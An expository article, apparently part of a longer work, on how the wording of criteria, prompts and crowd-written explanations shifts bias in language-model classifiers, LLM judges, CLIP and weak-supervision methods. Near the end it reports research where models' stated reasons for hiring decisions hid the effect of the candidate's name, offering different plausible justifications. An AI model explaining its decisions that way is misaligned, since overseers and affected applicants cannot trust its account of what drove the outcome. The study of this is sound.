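Much newer models also make mistakes with "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the first question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna about 52%.

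Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined four open models and found that "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". If the original answer has strong support, the weakening isn't enough to stop the repetition. By analogy, "applicants over 60 are not high-risk" might fail in a model that already strongly associates age with risk, which is where it is most needed.

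Few people would ask these questions, so the error rates may not carry over to class descriptions. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) tested more ordinary judgements and found a similar problem, at least in open-source models. Those models endorsed an action 29% of the time when the prompt said someone should do it. When the prompt said someone should *not* do it, they rejected the statement 80% of the time, in effect endorsing the action. Commercial models did this much less.

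### Reading all the criteria at once

A prompted language model usually receives the whole description and the case in a single text. It doesn't score each sentence separately, so there are no sentence scores to average and the 6/n rule does not apply. A clause about men might have no effect on its own but a large effect next to a clause about job stability, if together they lead the model to count a woman's career break more heavily against her.

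Researchers have measured this kind of interaction in language models that grade answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the verdicts models gave when they judged each criterion alone and when they judged it as part of the full list. For Qwen3-32B on a set of medical conversations, the two verdicts matched 88.7% of the time. But because each conversation had many criteria, the verdicts matched on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain much of the disagreement, since repeating a test with a different random seed gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time.

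Even reordering the criteria could flip a verdict. The study varied the description and kept the answers fixed, which is the right way to find the description's effect, but the answers had no demographic labels. The study still shows that testing each sentence of a loan policy separately could miss a bias that appears only when the sentences are together.

Quantifiers also work differently here, because nobody assigns them a strength. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to convert eleven probability expressions into numbers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but tended to give higher numbers. For "possible", the models averaged about 51%, compared with 37% for people.

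Petridis and colleagues tested the words in isolation, but they also describe earlier work in which a model gave the same word a higher number when it judged the accompanying statement true. If a model has learned to rate men as safer borrowers, "men usually repay" may therefore affect its prediction more than "women usually repay" does.

### How a model fills in a vague criterion

The sentence "Approve reliable applicants" doesn't mention any group, but someone has to decide who is reliable. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that language models tend to settle on one meaning for such open terms, without the debate that people would have about them. In one example, a manager asks a model to find the most "qualified" candidate. The paper is conceptual, so it gives reasons to expect the problem but doesn't measure its size.

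Models are fairly good at filling in what a prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), models met an unstated requirement with more than 98% accuracy in 41.1% of cases. But what they filled in could change completely with a different prompt, and after a model update, performance got worse almost twice as often on unstated requirements as on stated ones. A bank that tested the word "reliable" in a class description on one version of a model could find that the next version applies it differently.

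Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked inside three small open models for something that could fill such a gap. They compared a model's internal activity on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". The average difference gave them a direction that represents expertise. They then changed only the person's stated sex, race or income in a prompt and measured how far the model's activity moved in that direction.

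The demographic details shifted the expertise score, even where the reading level of the model's answers barely changed. The groups with higher scores varied by model. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to White and Black people than to Hispanic and Asian people, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income people. Stating a relevant occupation usually reduced the differences in two of the models but often increased them in Gemma-2-9B.

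Fuentes and Mueller also showed that this direction can affect decisions. When they pushed Llama-3-8B away from expertise while it judged CVs for an IT job, its hiring rate fell from 95.3% to 41.2%. That is a much stronger intervention than changing a word in a CV, so the result doesn't show how much the representation matters in ordinary use. The study also varied the data about the person, not the criteria. Even so, a vague criterion such as "competent" plausibly lets these associations affect the decision more than "has three years' experience with Linux" would.

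The associations also don't always match historical discrimination. According to *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), language models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. The effects were small in models trained only on naturally occurring text and much larger in models trained further to follow human norms and preferences. An auditor who looks only for a preference for white men could therefore miss the bias that a vague criterion allows.

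### When the model does not follow the text

What a model learned in training can also override a clear description. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by attaching definitions to the wrong labels. In a set of news reports about protests, for example, the definition of a rally might appear under the name "march", so a model that followed the text would label rallies "march". Mistral-7B gave the label that the swapped definitions required in only 10.8% of cases, and gave the label that was correct before the swap in 55.8%.

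The figures were 12.9% and 20.9% on political violence in Pakistan, and 3.2% and 30.3% on sentences from party platforms. Most of the remaining answers matched neither version. Further training on labelled examples made two models more accurate on the normal task but also more likely to keep the original meanings after a swap. Changing the labels on worked examples in the prompt did redirect the models' answers.

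A slanted definition may not affect a model's predictions, which protects applicants, but a corrected definition may not affect them either, especially if a lender has trained the model on past decisions. Mishra and colleagues varied the description and kept the texts fixed, but swapping familiar names is an extreme change, and their main results come from small models. A larger model may well follow an ordinary edit to a loan policy more closely.

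### Can the wording predict the verdict by itself?

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked whether the text of a criterion is enough to predict a model's verdict. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether answers to health questions met clinicians' criteria. They then trained a separate classifier to predict those verdicts from the criteria alone.

The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which of four models had written the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so always guessing the same verdict gives 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because, for answers by the model Gemma, the classifier was right 82.6% of the time, but always guessing the more common verdict would have been right 89.4%.

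Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the wording of the criteria, because a criterion that demands an exact drug dose is harder to meet than one that asks for general advice. Bagaria and colleagues therefore reversed the criteria and kept the answers the same. The verdict reversed as expected for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. When they kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that violated it, the judge changed its verdict correctly in 37.7% of pairs.

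The low rates for reversed criteria call for some caution because, in most of Gemma's cases, the judge marked both the original criterion and its opposite as "not met". That can be correct, since an answer that never mentions a dose gives neither the right dose nor the wrong one. The test with altered answers is more convincing because the judge missed changes in what it was supposed to assess.

Bagaria and colleagues did not test for demographic bias, and a criterion that makes refusal more likely for everyone does not necessarily treat a matched pair differently. But it could still change the gap in approval rates. If more women than men are just above the cut-off, harsher wording will push more women below it, even though the wording lowers every score by the same amount.

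### Matching an image to the text of a label

An image classifier such as CLIP compares vectors instead of reading criteria. If x is the vector for an image and t_c is the vector for the text of label c, the probability of that label is:

P(c | x) = exp(cos(x, t_c)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(x, t_k)/τ)

The sum runs over all the labels, and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the model favours the closest match. In CLIP's training, 1/τ could be as high as 100. At that value, a label with a cosine similarity of 0.26 gets a probability of 0.73 and a rival with 0.25 gets 0.27, the same odds as in the loan illustration. A rewording that moves a label's vector only slightly can therefore change the predicted label.

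A photograph of a person usually shows their apparent age and sex, so the image often indicates the person's group even when nobody has recorded it. The text doesn't have to name the group either. If CLIP has learned to associate "nurse" with women, the vector for "a photo of a nurse" will be closer to photographs of women.

Menon and Vondrick replaced the single label text with a list of visual features, or descriptors. The score for a category is the average over its list:

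score(c) = (1/m) × Σ φ(d, x)

Here m is the number of descriptors and φ(d, x) measures how well descriptor d fits the image. The descriptor lists raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images, by 3 to 5 percentage points compared with category names alone.

As in ExEnt, averaging reduces each descriptor's effect but does not eliminate it. Suppose "a groom wearing a tuxedo" is one of five descriptors for "wedding", and its similarity is 0.30 to a photograph of a groom in a tuxedo but 0.20 to one of a groom in a kimono. This descriptor lowers the kimono photograph's average by 0.10/5 = 0.02 relative to the tuxedo photograph's. That is enough for "wedding" to lose to a category that would otherwise be 0.01 behind.

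Each descriptor also includes the category name, as in "wedding, which has a groom wearing a tuxedo". CLIP's own association between "wedding" and Western ceremonies can therefore affect the score of every descriptor, including those unrelated to clothes.

The averaging also limits how someone can repair the list. If Menon and Vondrick had added a kimono and a dashiki to the same list as the tuxedo, every couple would have scored badly on the clothes they weren't wearing. They instead made separate lists for different traditions and labelled an image "wedding" if any one of the lists scored higher than the other categories.

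## What happens when descriptions from many people are combined?

A lender could ask five loan officers to describe "approve" instead of one, hoping that the majority outvotes anyone with a prejudice. This works only if the officers' prejudices are independent. Suppose each officer has a 20% chance of writing a sentence that favours men. If the chances are independent, at least three of the five write such a sentence only about 6% of the time. If all five picked up their prejudice from the same place, either all of them write such a sentence or none do. The chance of a biased majority is then 20%, the same as with one officer.

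### When a crowd makes a small bias larger

Majority voting can strengthen a weak prejudice that all the teachers share. Suppose men and women are equally good applicants, but each teacher's description leads to approval for 55% of men and 45% of women. If the votes are otherwise independent, a majority vote widens that gap.

| Votes per applicant | Men approved | Women approved | Gap in points |
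|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 15.0 |
| 11 | 63.3% | 36.7% | 26.6 |
| 101 | 84.4% | 15.6% | 68.8 |

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, derived an upper limit on the majority's approval-rate gap. If the voters' biases point the same way, the limit grows with the square root of the number of voters. They conclude that majority voting in a small crowd is "a bias accumulator rather than a filter". The actual gap may be smaller than the limit, but in their simulation of fairly competent voters, majority voting did amplify the bias when there were fewer than 15 voters.

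Large crowds do better if enough voters are reliable for both groups. As the crowd grows, the majority's gap then quickly approaches the gap in the true labels. If the remaining voters are always wrong, the reliable share must exceed 1/(1 + 2ε), where ε is how far the reliable voters' accuracy exceeds 50%. That is two-thirds of the crowd if reliable voters are right 75% of the time, and 83% if they are right 60% of the time. If the "true" labels record unfair decisions, such a crowd will closely reproduce the unfairness.

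In one dataset that Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh (2023) studied in *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms*, crowd workers predicted whether 1,000 defendants in Florida would reoffend, with 20 workers judging each set of 50 defendants. When the researchers sorted the workers into bands by accuracy, the gaps between groups of defendants ranged from 0.36 to 0.62 across the bands. Majority voting produced a gap of 0.166, so combining the votes probably canceled much of the individual bias. Some of the workers' gaps must have been due to chance, though, because each worker saw so few defendants.

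Two more sophisticated methods, which estimate each worker's reliability, raised accuracy only from 65.8% to about 66.4%, and the gap grew slightly, to 0.183 and 0.184. Removing the unfair workers didn't solve the problem either, because many of them were accurate and some defendants were left with no votes. The study varied how votes were combined and kept the defendants the same. The workers judged cases directly rather than writing class descriptions.

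### How TALC decides which explanations to trust

TALC, the method that Wei and colleagues built for combining explanations, starts with a grid of provisional labels. Each row is a case, each column is an explanation, and each cell is the label that the classifier gives the case when it sees only that explanation:

M_ij = label for case i using explanation j

Three methods turn a row of the grid into one decision. ExEnt averages the underlying scores, as in the example about married men. Majority voting picks the most common label in the row. Both give every explanation equal influence, while TALC learns a weight for each one.

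Wei and colleagues define two factors for each cell. The accuracy factor is 1 if the provisional label matches the true label and 0 otherwise. The propensity factor is 1 if the explanation gives any label and 0 if it abstains. Each explanation has a weight for each factor, so m explanations need 2m weights.

With two labels and no abstentions, an explanation that is right a fraction p of the time should have an accuracy weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). That is 1.39 for an explanation that is right 80% of the time and 0.41 for one that is right 60% of the time. One 80% explanation can therefore outvote three 60% explanations, whose weights add up to 1.22.

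TALC does not have the true labels, so it estimates them together with the weight of each explanation, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM). In outline, EM starts with rough guesses at the labels, checks how often each explanation matches them and gives more weight to those that match often. It then uses the new weights to revise the guesses, and repeats. An explanation therefore gains influence by matching the emerging consensus, even if that consensus is wrong.

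ExEnt always gives a label, so TALC's propensity factor made no difference in the main tests. With a variant of ExEnt that could abstain, TALC averaged 32.5% accuracy, compared with 14.6% for simple averaging. Abstaining matters for biased sentences because a sentence like "married men are approved" should not affect the decision about a woman. But even if the classifier abstains on women, the sentence still adds a vote for approving married men.

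### What the TALC experiments measured

Wei and colleagues tested TALC on six CLUES tasks. Average accuracy was 35.6% for ExEnt, 36.0% for majority voting and 38.8% for TALC. Most of TALC's advantage over ExEnt came from two tasks that do not concern people, tic-tac-toe and car evaluation. On the three tasks about people, the changes were small:

| Task | ExEnt | Majority vote | TALC |
|---|---|---|---|
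| Contraceptive choice | 42.7% | 43.7% | 43.8% |
| Liver disease | 48.7% | 40.0% | 47.8% |
| Travel insurance | 31.9% | 33.9% | 34.2% |

With three larger language models as the classifier, TALC also beat majority voting on average. Both methods usually beat putting all the explanations into one prompt. For Flan-T5, the averages were 50.3% for TALC, 44.1% for majority voting and 44.4% for the single prompt.

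The researchers then reversed the labels in the three most accurate explanations for each task, and average accuracy fell from 38.8% to 31.5%. On car evaluation, however, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 21.4%, perhaps because even the best explanations for that task were wrong more often than right. In a milder test, they added the worst explanation to the best three, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points. When they instead chose explanations by how natural another language model rated their wording, adding a poor one raised accuracy by 0.6 points.

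All these tests measured accuracy, not gaps between groups, and the travel insurance result shows that accuracy is a poor measure of those gaps. Several individual explanations also scored exactly 34.2% on that task, and one scored exactly 65.8%, which add up to 100%. This is probably because 34.2% of the customers bought insurance and the classifier predicted that everyone would. If so, TALC was wrong about most people, but the gap between its predictions for older and younger customers was zero.

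A reversed label is also a poor substitute for a prejudiced sentence. Reversing a good explanation makes it wrong about most of the people it covers, so it tends to disagree with the other explanations. But a sentence that favours men may be right fairly often, and other teachers may have written something similar.

### Why agreement can look like accuracy

A short derivation shows how a shared prejudice can come to be trusted. It depends on assumptions about the votes and is not an experimental result. The formula comes from *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which estimates the accuracy of labelling sources without true labels.

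Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be three teachers' votes on an applicant, with +1 for approve and −1 for refuse. Let Y be the right answer, also +1 or −1. A teacher's accuracy score is a = E[vY], where E means the average over all applicants. The score is 1 for a teacher who is always right and 0 for one who is right half the time.

Now assume that the teachers' errors are independent and equally common for both right answers. Since Y² = 1, the average product of two teachers' votes is:

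E[v₁v₂] = E[v₁Y · v₂Y] = a₁a₂

Anyone can calculate the left side from the votes alone. The same equation for the other two pairs makes it possible to solve for each teacher's score:

a₁² = E[v₁v₂] · E[v₁v₃] / E[v₂v₃]

Suppose all three teachers approve every man and refuse every woman. They always agree, so each average is 1 and a₁² = 1 · 1/1 = 1. The formula gives all three a perfect score. But if half of the men and half of the women would repay, these teachers are right only half the time, and their true score is 0. The formula fails because their errors are not independent, since all three misjudge the same people.

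TALC does not use this formula, but EM can fail in a similar way. Suppose two fair teachers, who judge 80% of men and 80% of women correctly, join the three prejudiced ones. If EM starts from the majority's labels, the prejudiced teachers win every vote, so the first guess is "approve men, refuse women". The prejudiced teachers match that guess 100% of the time. The fair teachers match it 50% of the time, which gives them a weight of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so after one round the two teachers who know something useful have no influence.

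A partial prejudice is more realistic. In the next example, three teachers are equally accurate, but two of them favour men. Half the men and half the women would repay, and the teachers' votes are independent once the applicant's sex and the right answer are known.

| | Each of two teachers who favour men | Fair teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Approves men who would repay | 85% | 70% |
| Approves women who would repay | 55% | 70% |
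| Approves men who would not repay | 45% | 30% |
| Approves women who would not repay | 15% | 30% |
| True accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy estimated by the formula | 75% | 66% |

The two prejudiced teachers agree more often than their accuracy would explain, and the formula counts the extra agreement as skill. Their average product with each other is 0.25, and each one's average product with the fair teacher is 0.16. Each prejudiced teacher therefore gets a squared score of 0.25 × 0.16/0.16 = 0.25, and the fair teacher gets 0.16 × 0.16/0.25 = 0.10. The formula would give more weight to the teachers who favour men than to the fair one.

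Fu and colleagues let the user specify which sources depend on each other, and then apply the formula only to groups of three independent sources. If there is a second fair teacher, each prejudiced teacher can be scored alongside the two fair ones. All the averages are then 0.16, and every teacher gets the correct accuracy score of 70%. This stops the prejudiced teachers from gaining extra weight, but they still approve 65% of men and 35% of women, which the accuracy score does not show.

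Popular software libraries commonly ignore dependencies among labelling functions because they are difficult to specify correctly, according to *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (2021). Software can instead try to detect them from the votes. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) describes a test with several copies of a labelling function that voted at random. Such copies can outvote the useful functions if they are treated as independent, but the method detected the dependence and prevented this.

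Teachers may be harder to separate than exact copies. *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) notes that sources often become dependent because they use the same input or the same body of knowledge. This applies to teachers who study the same sixteen rows or grew up with the same stereotype. If every teacher has the prejudice, there is no independent vote to compare theirs with.

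### Rules that work for only one group

A rule can also be unfair because it is much less accurate for one group. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that uses a minimum credit score. Immigrants have had less time to build credit, so a rule that works for other applicants may reject many immigrants who would repay.

In their model, each labelling function works best for a certain kind of case and gets worse as cases become less similar to it. If d is the distance from the ideal case and θ is the function's strength:

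P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2θ/(1 + d)))

With θ = 1.5, the function is right 95% of the time at d = 0, 65% at d = 4 and 52% at d = 29. Shin and colleagues prove that as one group's average distance grows without limit, the function's accuracy for that group falls to chance (50%), while its accuracy for the other group may stay the same. Checking the data for bias is not enough, because this can happen even if the true labels are perfectly fair.

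The theorem describes an extreme case and depends on the model. It also shows why the choice of measure matters. If half of each group would repay, a function that is 95% accurate for one group and guesses at random for the other can approve half of each group. The gap in approval rates is then zero, but the gap in true-positive rates is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45.

Their correction, called source bias mitigation, changes the votes before anything combines them:

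1. Estimate each rule's accuracy separately for each group, using the formula for three voters.
2. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, select the group with the lower accuracy for correction.
3. Transform that group's records so that, as a whole, they resemble the other group's. This step uses optimal transport, a way of moving one set of points onto another with the least total movement. One version of the method skips it.
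4. For each record in the selected group, find the most similar record in the other group and copy the rule's vote on it.
5. Combine the corrected votes and train a classifier on the resulting labels.

For example, suppose immigrants' credit scores average 620 with a standard deviation of 40, and other applicants' scores average 700 with a standard deviation of 50. An immigrant with a score of 660 is one standard deviation above average, which corresponds to 750 in the other group. A rule that requires at least 680 would reject this applicant on the original score but approve them on the matched one. The correction relies on the assumption that people in the same relative position are equally likely to repay. It also treats applicants differently by group, which could raise a legal problem in lending.

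### Results on income and bank marketing data

Shin and colleagues tested the method on Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, and on a Portuguese bank's records of who opened a deposit account. Their hand-written rules included protected attributes. For Adult, one rule predicted a high income for married people, another for certain racial groups and a third for people from Germany, Japan, Greece or China.

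The paper describes the comparison groups for Adult as men and women in one place and as age groups in another. The shares of high earners, 30% and 11%, match the figures for men and women in Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*. The groups for the bank data are people under 25 and everyone else.

| Data and method | Accuracy | F1 | Approval-rate gap | True-positive gap |
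|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult** | | | | |
| True labels | 0.824 | 0.564 | 0.216 | 0.331 |
| Rules, no correction | 0.717 | 0.587 | 0.475 | 0.325 |
| Matching without transport | 0.720 | 0.592 | 0.439 | 0.273 |
| Linear transport | 0.560 | 0.472 | 0.893 | 0.980 |
| Sinkhorn transport | 0.723 | 0.590 | 0.429 | 0.261 |
| **Bank marketing** | | | | |
| True labels | 0.912 | 0.518 | 0.128 | 0.117 |
| Rules, no correction | 0.674 | 0.258 | 0.543 | 0.450 |
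| Matching without transport | 0.876 | 0.550 | 0.106 | 0.064 |
| Linear transport | 0.892 | 0.304 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| Sinkhorn transport | 0.847 | 0.515 | 0.122 | 0.080 |

Linear transport applies one formula to every record in the group, while Sinkhorn transport moves each record towards a weighted average of similar ones. The rows for true labels show the results of an ordinary classifier trained on the correct labels.

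On both datasets, the uncorrected rules produced a much larger approval-rate gap than the true labels did. In each case, one rule probably explains much of the gap. The rule about married people produced a gap of 0.447 between the sexes on its own, and a rule that single people would open an account produced a gap of 0.602 between the age groups. Salimi and colleagues report that the Adult data contain more married men than married women, and that "income" may mean a couple's joint income. A rule about marriage can therefore favour men without mentioning sex.

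The correction worked well on the bank data. The paper's headline figures, a 32% improvement in accuracy and an 82.5% reduction in the approval-rate gap, correspond to the results for linear transport on this dataset. Matching without transport looks like the better choice, because it had a similar approval-rate gap and a much higher F1 score.

On Adult, two versions helped only slightly, and linear transport made the approval-rate gap almost as large as it could be. Shin and colleagues suspected that the coding of categories such as occupation had distorted the distances between records, so they turned each row into sentences, converted the sentences into vectors with a language model and repeated the test. With Sinkhorn transport, the gap fell to 0.000 and accuracy rose to 0.782, but F1, which reflects how well the classifier identifies high earners, fell from 0.587 without correction to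 0.448.

Source bias mitigation would probably miss the shared prejudice in the derivation. It looks for rules that are less accurate for one group, but a rule can favour men while being equally accurate for both sexes. Teachers who vote only by sex agree perfectly about men and about women, so Step 1 would give them a perfect score in both groups and leave their votes unchanged. The partly prejudiced teachers would also pass, because they are right about 70% of men and 70% of women.

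### Correcting the combined decision

In 2019, Salimi and colleagues called for ways to find biased labelling sources and "combine their votes fairly". The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a way to choose workers that maximises accuracy while meeting a fairness requirement, such as equal false positive rates. *GFLC* (2025) corrects labels in a biased dataset when the errors depend on group membership, but does not address how to combine several sources.

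Singer and colleagues' method, FairCrowd, adjusts the final decision by applying a different cut-off for each group to the estimated probabilities. It changes the cut-offs only as far as needed to bring the approval-rate gap below a chosen limit. With two groups of equal size, the cut-offs might move from 0.50 for both to 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women. Cases exactly at a cut-off may get a random label.

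On the defendant data, FairCrowd with majority voting kept about the same F1 score however strict the limit was. In other tests, a stricter limit usually lowered F1. The experiments used people's votes on cases, not written explanations, but TALC also estimates a probability for each label, so the same adjustment should be possible.

FairCrowd can detect a prejudice that every teacher shares, because it compares approval rates rather than scoring teachers by how much they agree. It cannot supply information that the teachers left out. If all of them vote only by sex, it can equalise the approval rates but cannot identify which women would repay.

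## Can wording that names no group still disadvantage one?

Even after an employer deletes words such as "men" or "young" from its job postings, the remaining words can make a model treat groups differently. In experiments, words such as "competitive" and "polished" changed the gap between groups, as did a company's statement of its values, although none of this wording named a group. The disadvantaged group was not always the one that employers have historically discriminated against.

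### "Dominant" and "supportive" workers

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested 40 invented job postings. Half used agentic words such as "ambitious", "decisive" and "competitive", which stress dominance and achievement. The other half used communal words such as "supportive", "considerate" and "warm", which stress relationships and cooperation. The word lists came from a 2011 study by Gaucher and colleagues, who found that agentic postings weaken women's sense that they would belong in a job.

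Six small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters each) acted as recruitment agents and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The prompt included the candidate's sex and a statement that no other background was available. The study therefore varied both the description and the data about the person.

| Candidate | Agentic posting | Communal posting |
|---|---|---|
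| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 |
| Men's lead over women | 0.13 | −0.42 |

The description changes the gap between men and women by 0.13 − (−0.42) = 0.55 points. For women, a randomly chosen communal score would be higher than a randomly chosen agentic score about 65% of the time, counting ties as half (effect size 0.309, where 0 means no difference and 1 means the communal score is always higher). For men, the figure is about 56% (0.118), and the difference between communal and agentic scores was not statistically significant.

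Men and women scored almost the same on agentic postings, and the larger gap was on communal postings, where women scored higher. Kitahara and Yamaguchi nevertheless call the result a penalty for women in agentic postings. They tested the change for each sex separately and did not report a test of whether the two changes differed.

The job titles changed along with the wording. The agentic postings included a regional director and a software architect, while the communal ones included a receptionist and an early childhood assistant. A model could simply have been recommending women for jobs that many women already do.

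To check this, Kitahara and Yamaguchi removed the job titles and ran the test again. Women still scored 0.69 points higher on the communal postings. When the models saw only the titles, neither sex's scores changed significantly. This suggests that the text matters more than the title, but the text often reveals the job. One communal posting asks the applicant to "care for young children with affectionate supervision", and one agentic posting describes running a plant floor. A cleaner test would describe the same job in both styles.

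### "Cultural fit" and race

The test for race did keep the job titles the same. Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 20 pairs of postings, each with an inclusive version and a version in what they call coded-exclusion language. In the inclusive posting for a sales representative, the employer promises equal opportunity and documented commissions. In the other, the employer wants someone whom longstanding customers will see as "one of us" and who is comfortable with a "golf-and-dinner networking style". The cues came from Rivera's research on elite firms, where interviewers favoured candidates who shared their hobbies and manners.

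The same six models, again as recruitment agents, gave these average scores:

| Candidate | Inclusive | Coded exclusion | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 | 0.324 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 | 0.646 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 | 0.758 |
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 | 0.742 |

Coded exclusion lowered everyone's score, and it lowered Black candidates' scores the most. White candidates had the lowest average under both wordings. Black candidates led them by 1.29 points with the inclusive postings and by 0.09 with the coded ones. The description effect on that gap is large, at 1.20 points, but on average the coded wording removed nearly all of Black candidates' lead without putting them behind.

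The models differ widely, which can't be seen in the averages. With inclusive postings, Gemma 3 rated non-White candidates up to 2.03 points above White ones. With coded-exclusion postings, Mistral rated non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones. An employer that used Mistral would get the result people usually fear from "cultural fit", and could not tell this from the average over six models.

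The experiment had no neutral posting, so it can't show how much of the change came from the coded wording and how much from the inclusive wording. Many of the inclusive postings also mention race, for instance by welcoming people "from all racial and ethnic backgrounds". If a model is given only the information that a candidate is Black, it isn't surprising that it recommends a job whose posting explicitly welcomes such candidates.

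The models were also choosing jobs for candidates rather than screening candidates for employers. A low score might therefore reflect a prediction that a Black candidate would be unhappy at a firm that values golf and tradition. That reason is kinder than prejudice, but a job board that relied on the scores would still show the candidate fewer of those jobs.

### What the race label adds

In another test, Kitahara and Yamaguchi had the models play job seekers, with and without a stated race, and rate their interest in the same postings.

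| Job seeker's race | Inclusive | Coded exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Not specified | 8.18 | 7.45 |
| White | 8.11 | 7.42 |
| Asian American | 8.43 | 7.35 |
| Hispanic American | 8.52 | 7.27 |
| Black or African American | 8.48 | 6.88 |

Coded exclusion reduced interest by 0.73 points when job seekers had no group label and by 1.60 points, or 0.87 more, when they were labeled as Black. Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that the label is the main cause of the difference between groups. This is partly true by definition, because a model can't treat groups differently if it has no information about who belongs to them.

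Job seekers labelled White scored within 0.07 points of unlabelled ones under both wordings, so the models scored people of unstated race much like White people. In the same models, adding the label "Black" raised interest by 0.30 points with the inclusive posting and lowered it by 0.57 points with the coded one.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi did not repeat this test with the models as recruiters. Sex made little difference when they combined it with race, with men and women of the same race differing by at most 0.16 points. The difference between agentic and communal postings for women also nearly disappeared when the models played job seekers (8.35 and 8.47).

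All these results come from small models, invented postings and candidates with no qualifications. Kitahara and Yamaguchi expect that such bare profiles exaggerate the effects, because a full CV would give a model other information to use. Each average also combines six models' ratings of the same 20 postings, so the 120 ratings are not independent and the results are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

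### Adding a company's values to the prompt

Real CVs and larger models reduce some of these problems. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used more than 100 real CVs of IT workers and changed the names and pronouns to signal race and sex. Models answered yes or no when asked whether the candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal.

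With a simple prompt, the models treated the groups nearly equally. Karvonen and Marks then added to the prompt a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and, in some cases, the job's location. Meta's page, for example, lists values such as "Move fast" and "Build awesome things". The table gives the share of candidates each model accepted, averaged over the four instructions.

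| Model | White, simple prompt | Black, simple prompt | White, Meta's text | Black, Meta's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 85.9% | 87.9% | 33.9% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.7% | 84.8% | 63.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.1% | 80.5% | 44.8% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 75.8% | 56.1% | 62.7% |

All four models favoured Black candidates when given Meta's text, which widened Mistral's gap from about 2 percentage points to nearly 12. The gaps between men and women were mostly smaller and favoured women. Text from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

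The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase about diversity from Meta's text, such as "people from all backgrounds", and retested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is unclear what did cause the gaps, because the researchers added the company's name, the location and the rest of the culture text together.

Demanding excellence had a similar effect. When Gemini wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its average racial gap with Meta's text was close to zero. The gap rose to about 7 points when Karvonen and Marks told it to accept only candidates in "approximately the top 10% of IT professionals". With one of the anti-bias instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White ones. The White acceptance rate was half the Black rate, far below the threshold in the four-fifths rule. "Top 10%" gives a cutoff but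 doesn't specify what makes one candidate better than another.

The gap also appeared when neither the description nor the CV named a group. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the CVs and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's text, Mistral favoured the graduates of the Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. A college can indicate an applicant's race, as a neighbourhood can in a mortgage application, though it may also indicate prestige.

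The models' stated reasons did not reveal any of this. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for references to race or sex, by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They also examined 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 had changed its decision when the name changed and again found none.

One of those CVs described about 20 years of IT work, mostly in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model wrote that her skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it wrote that his lack of experience at modern technology companies might keep him out of the top tier. Either explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so a manager who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the name had mattered.

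### The same criteria, weighed differently

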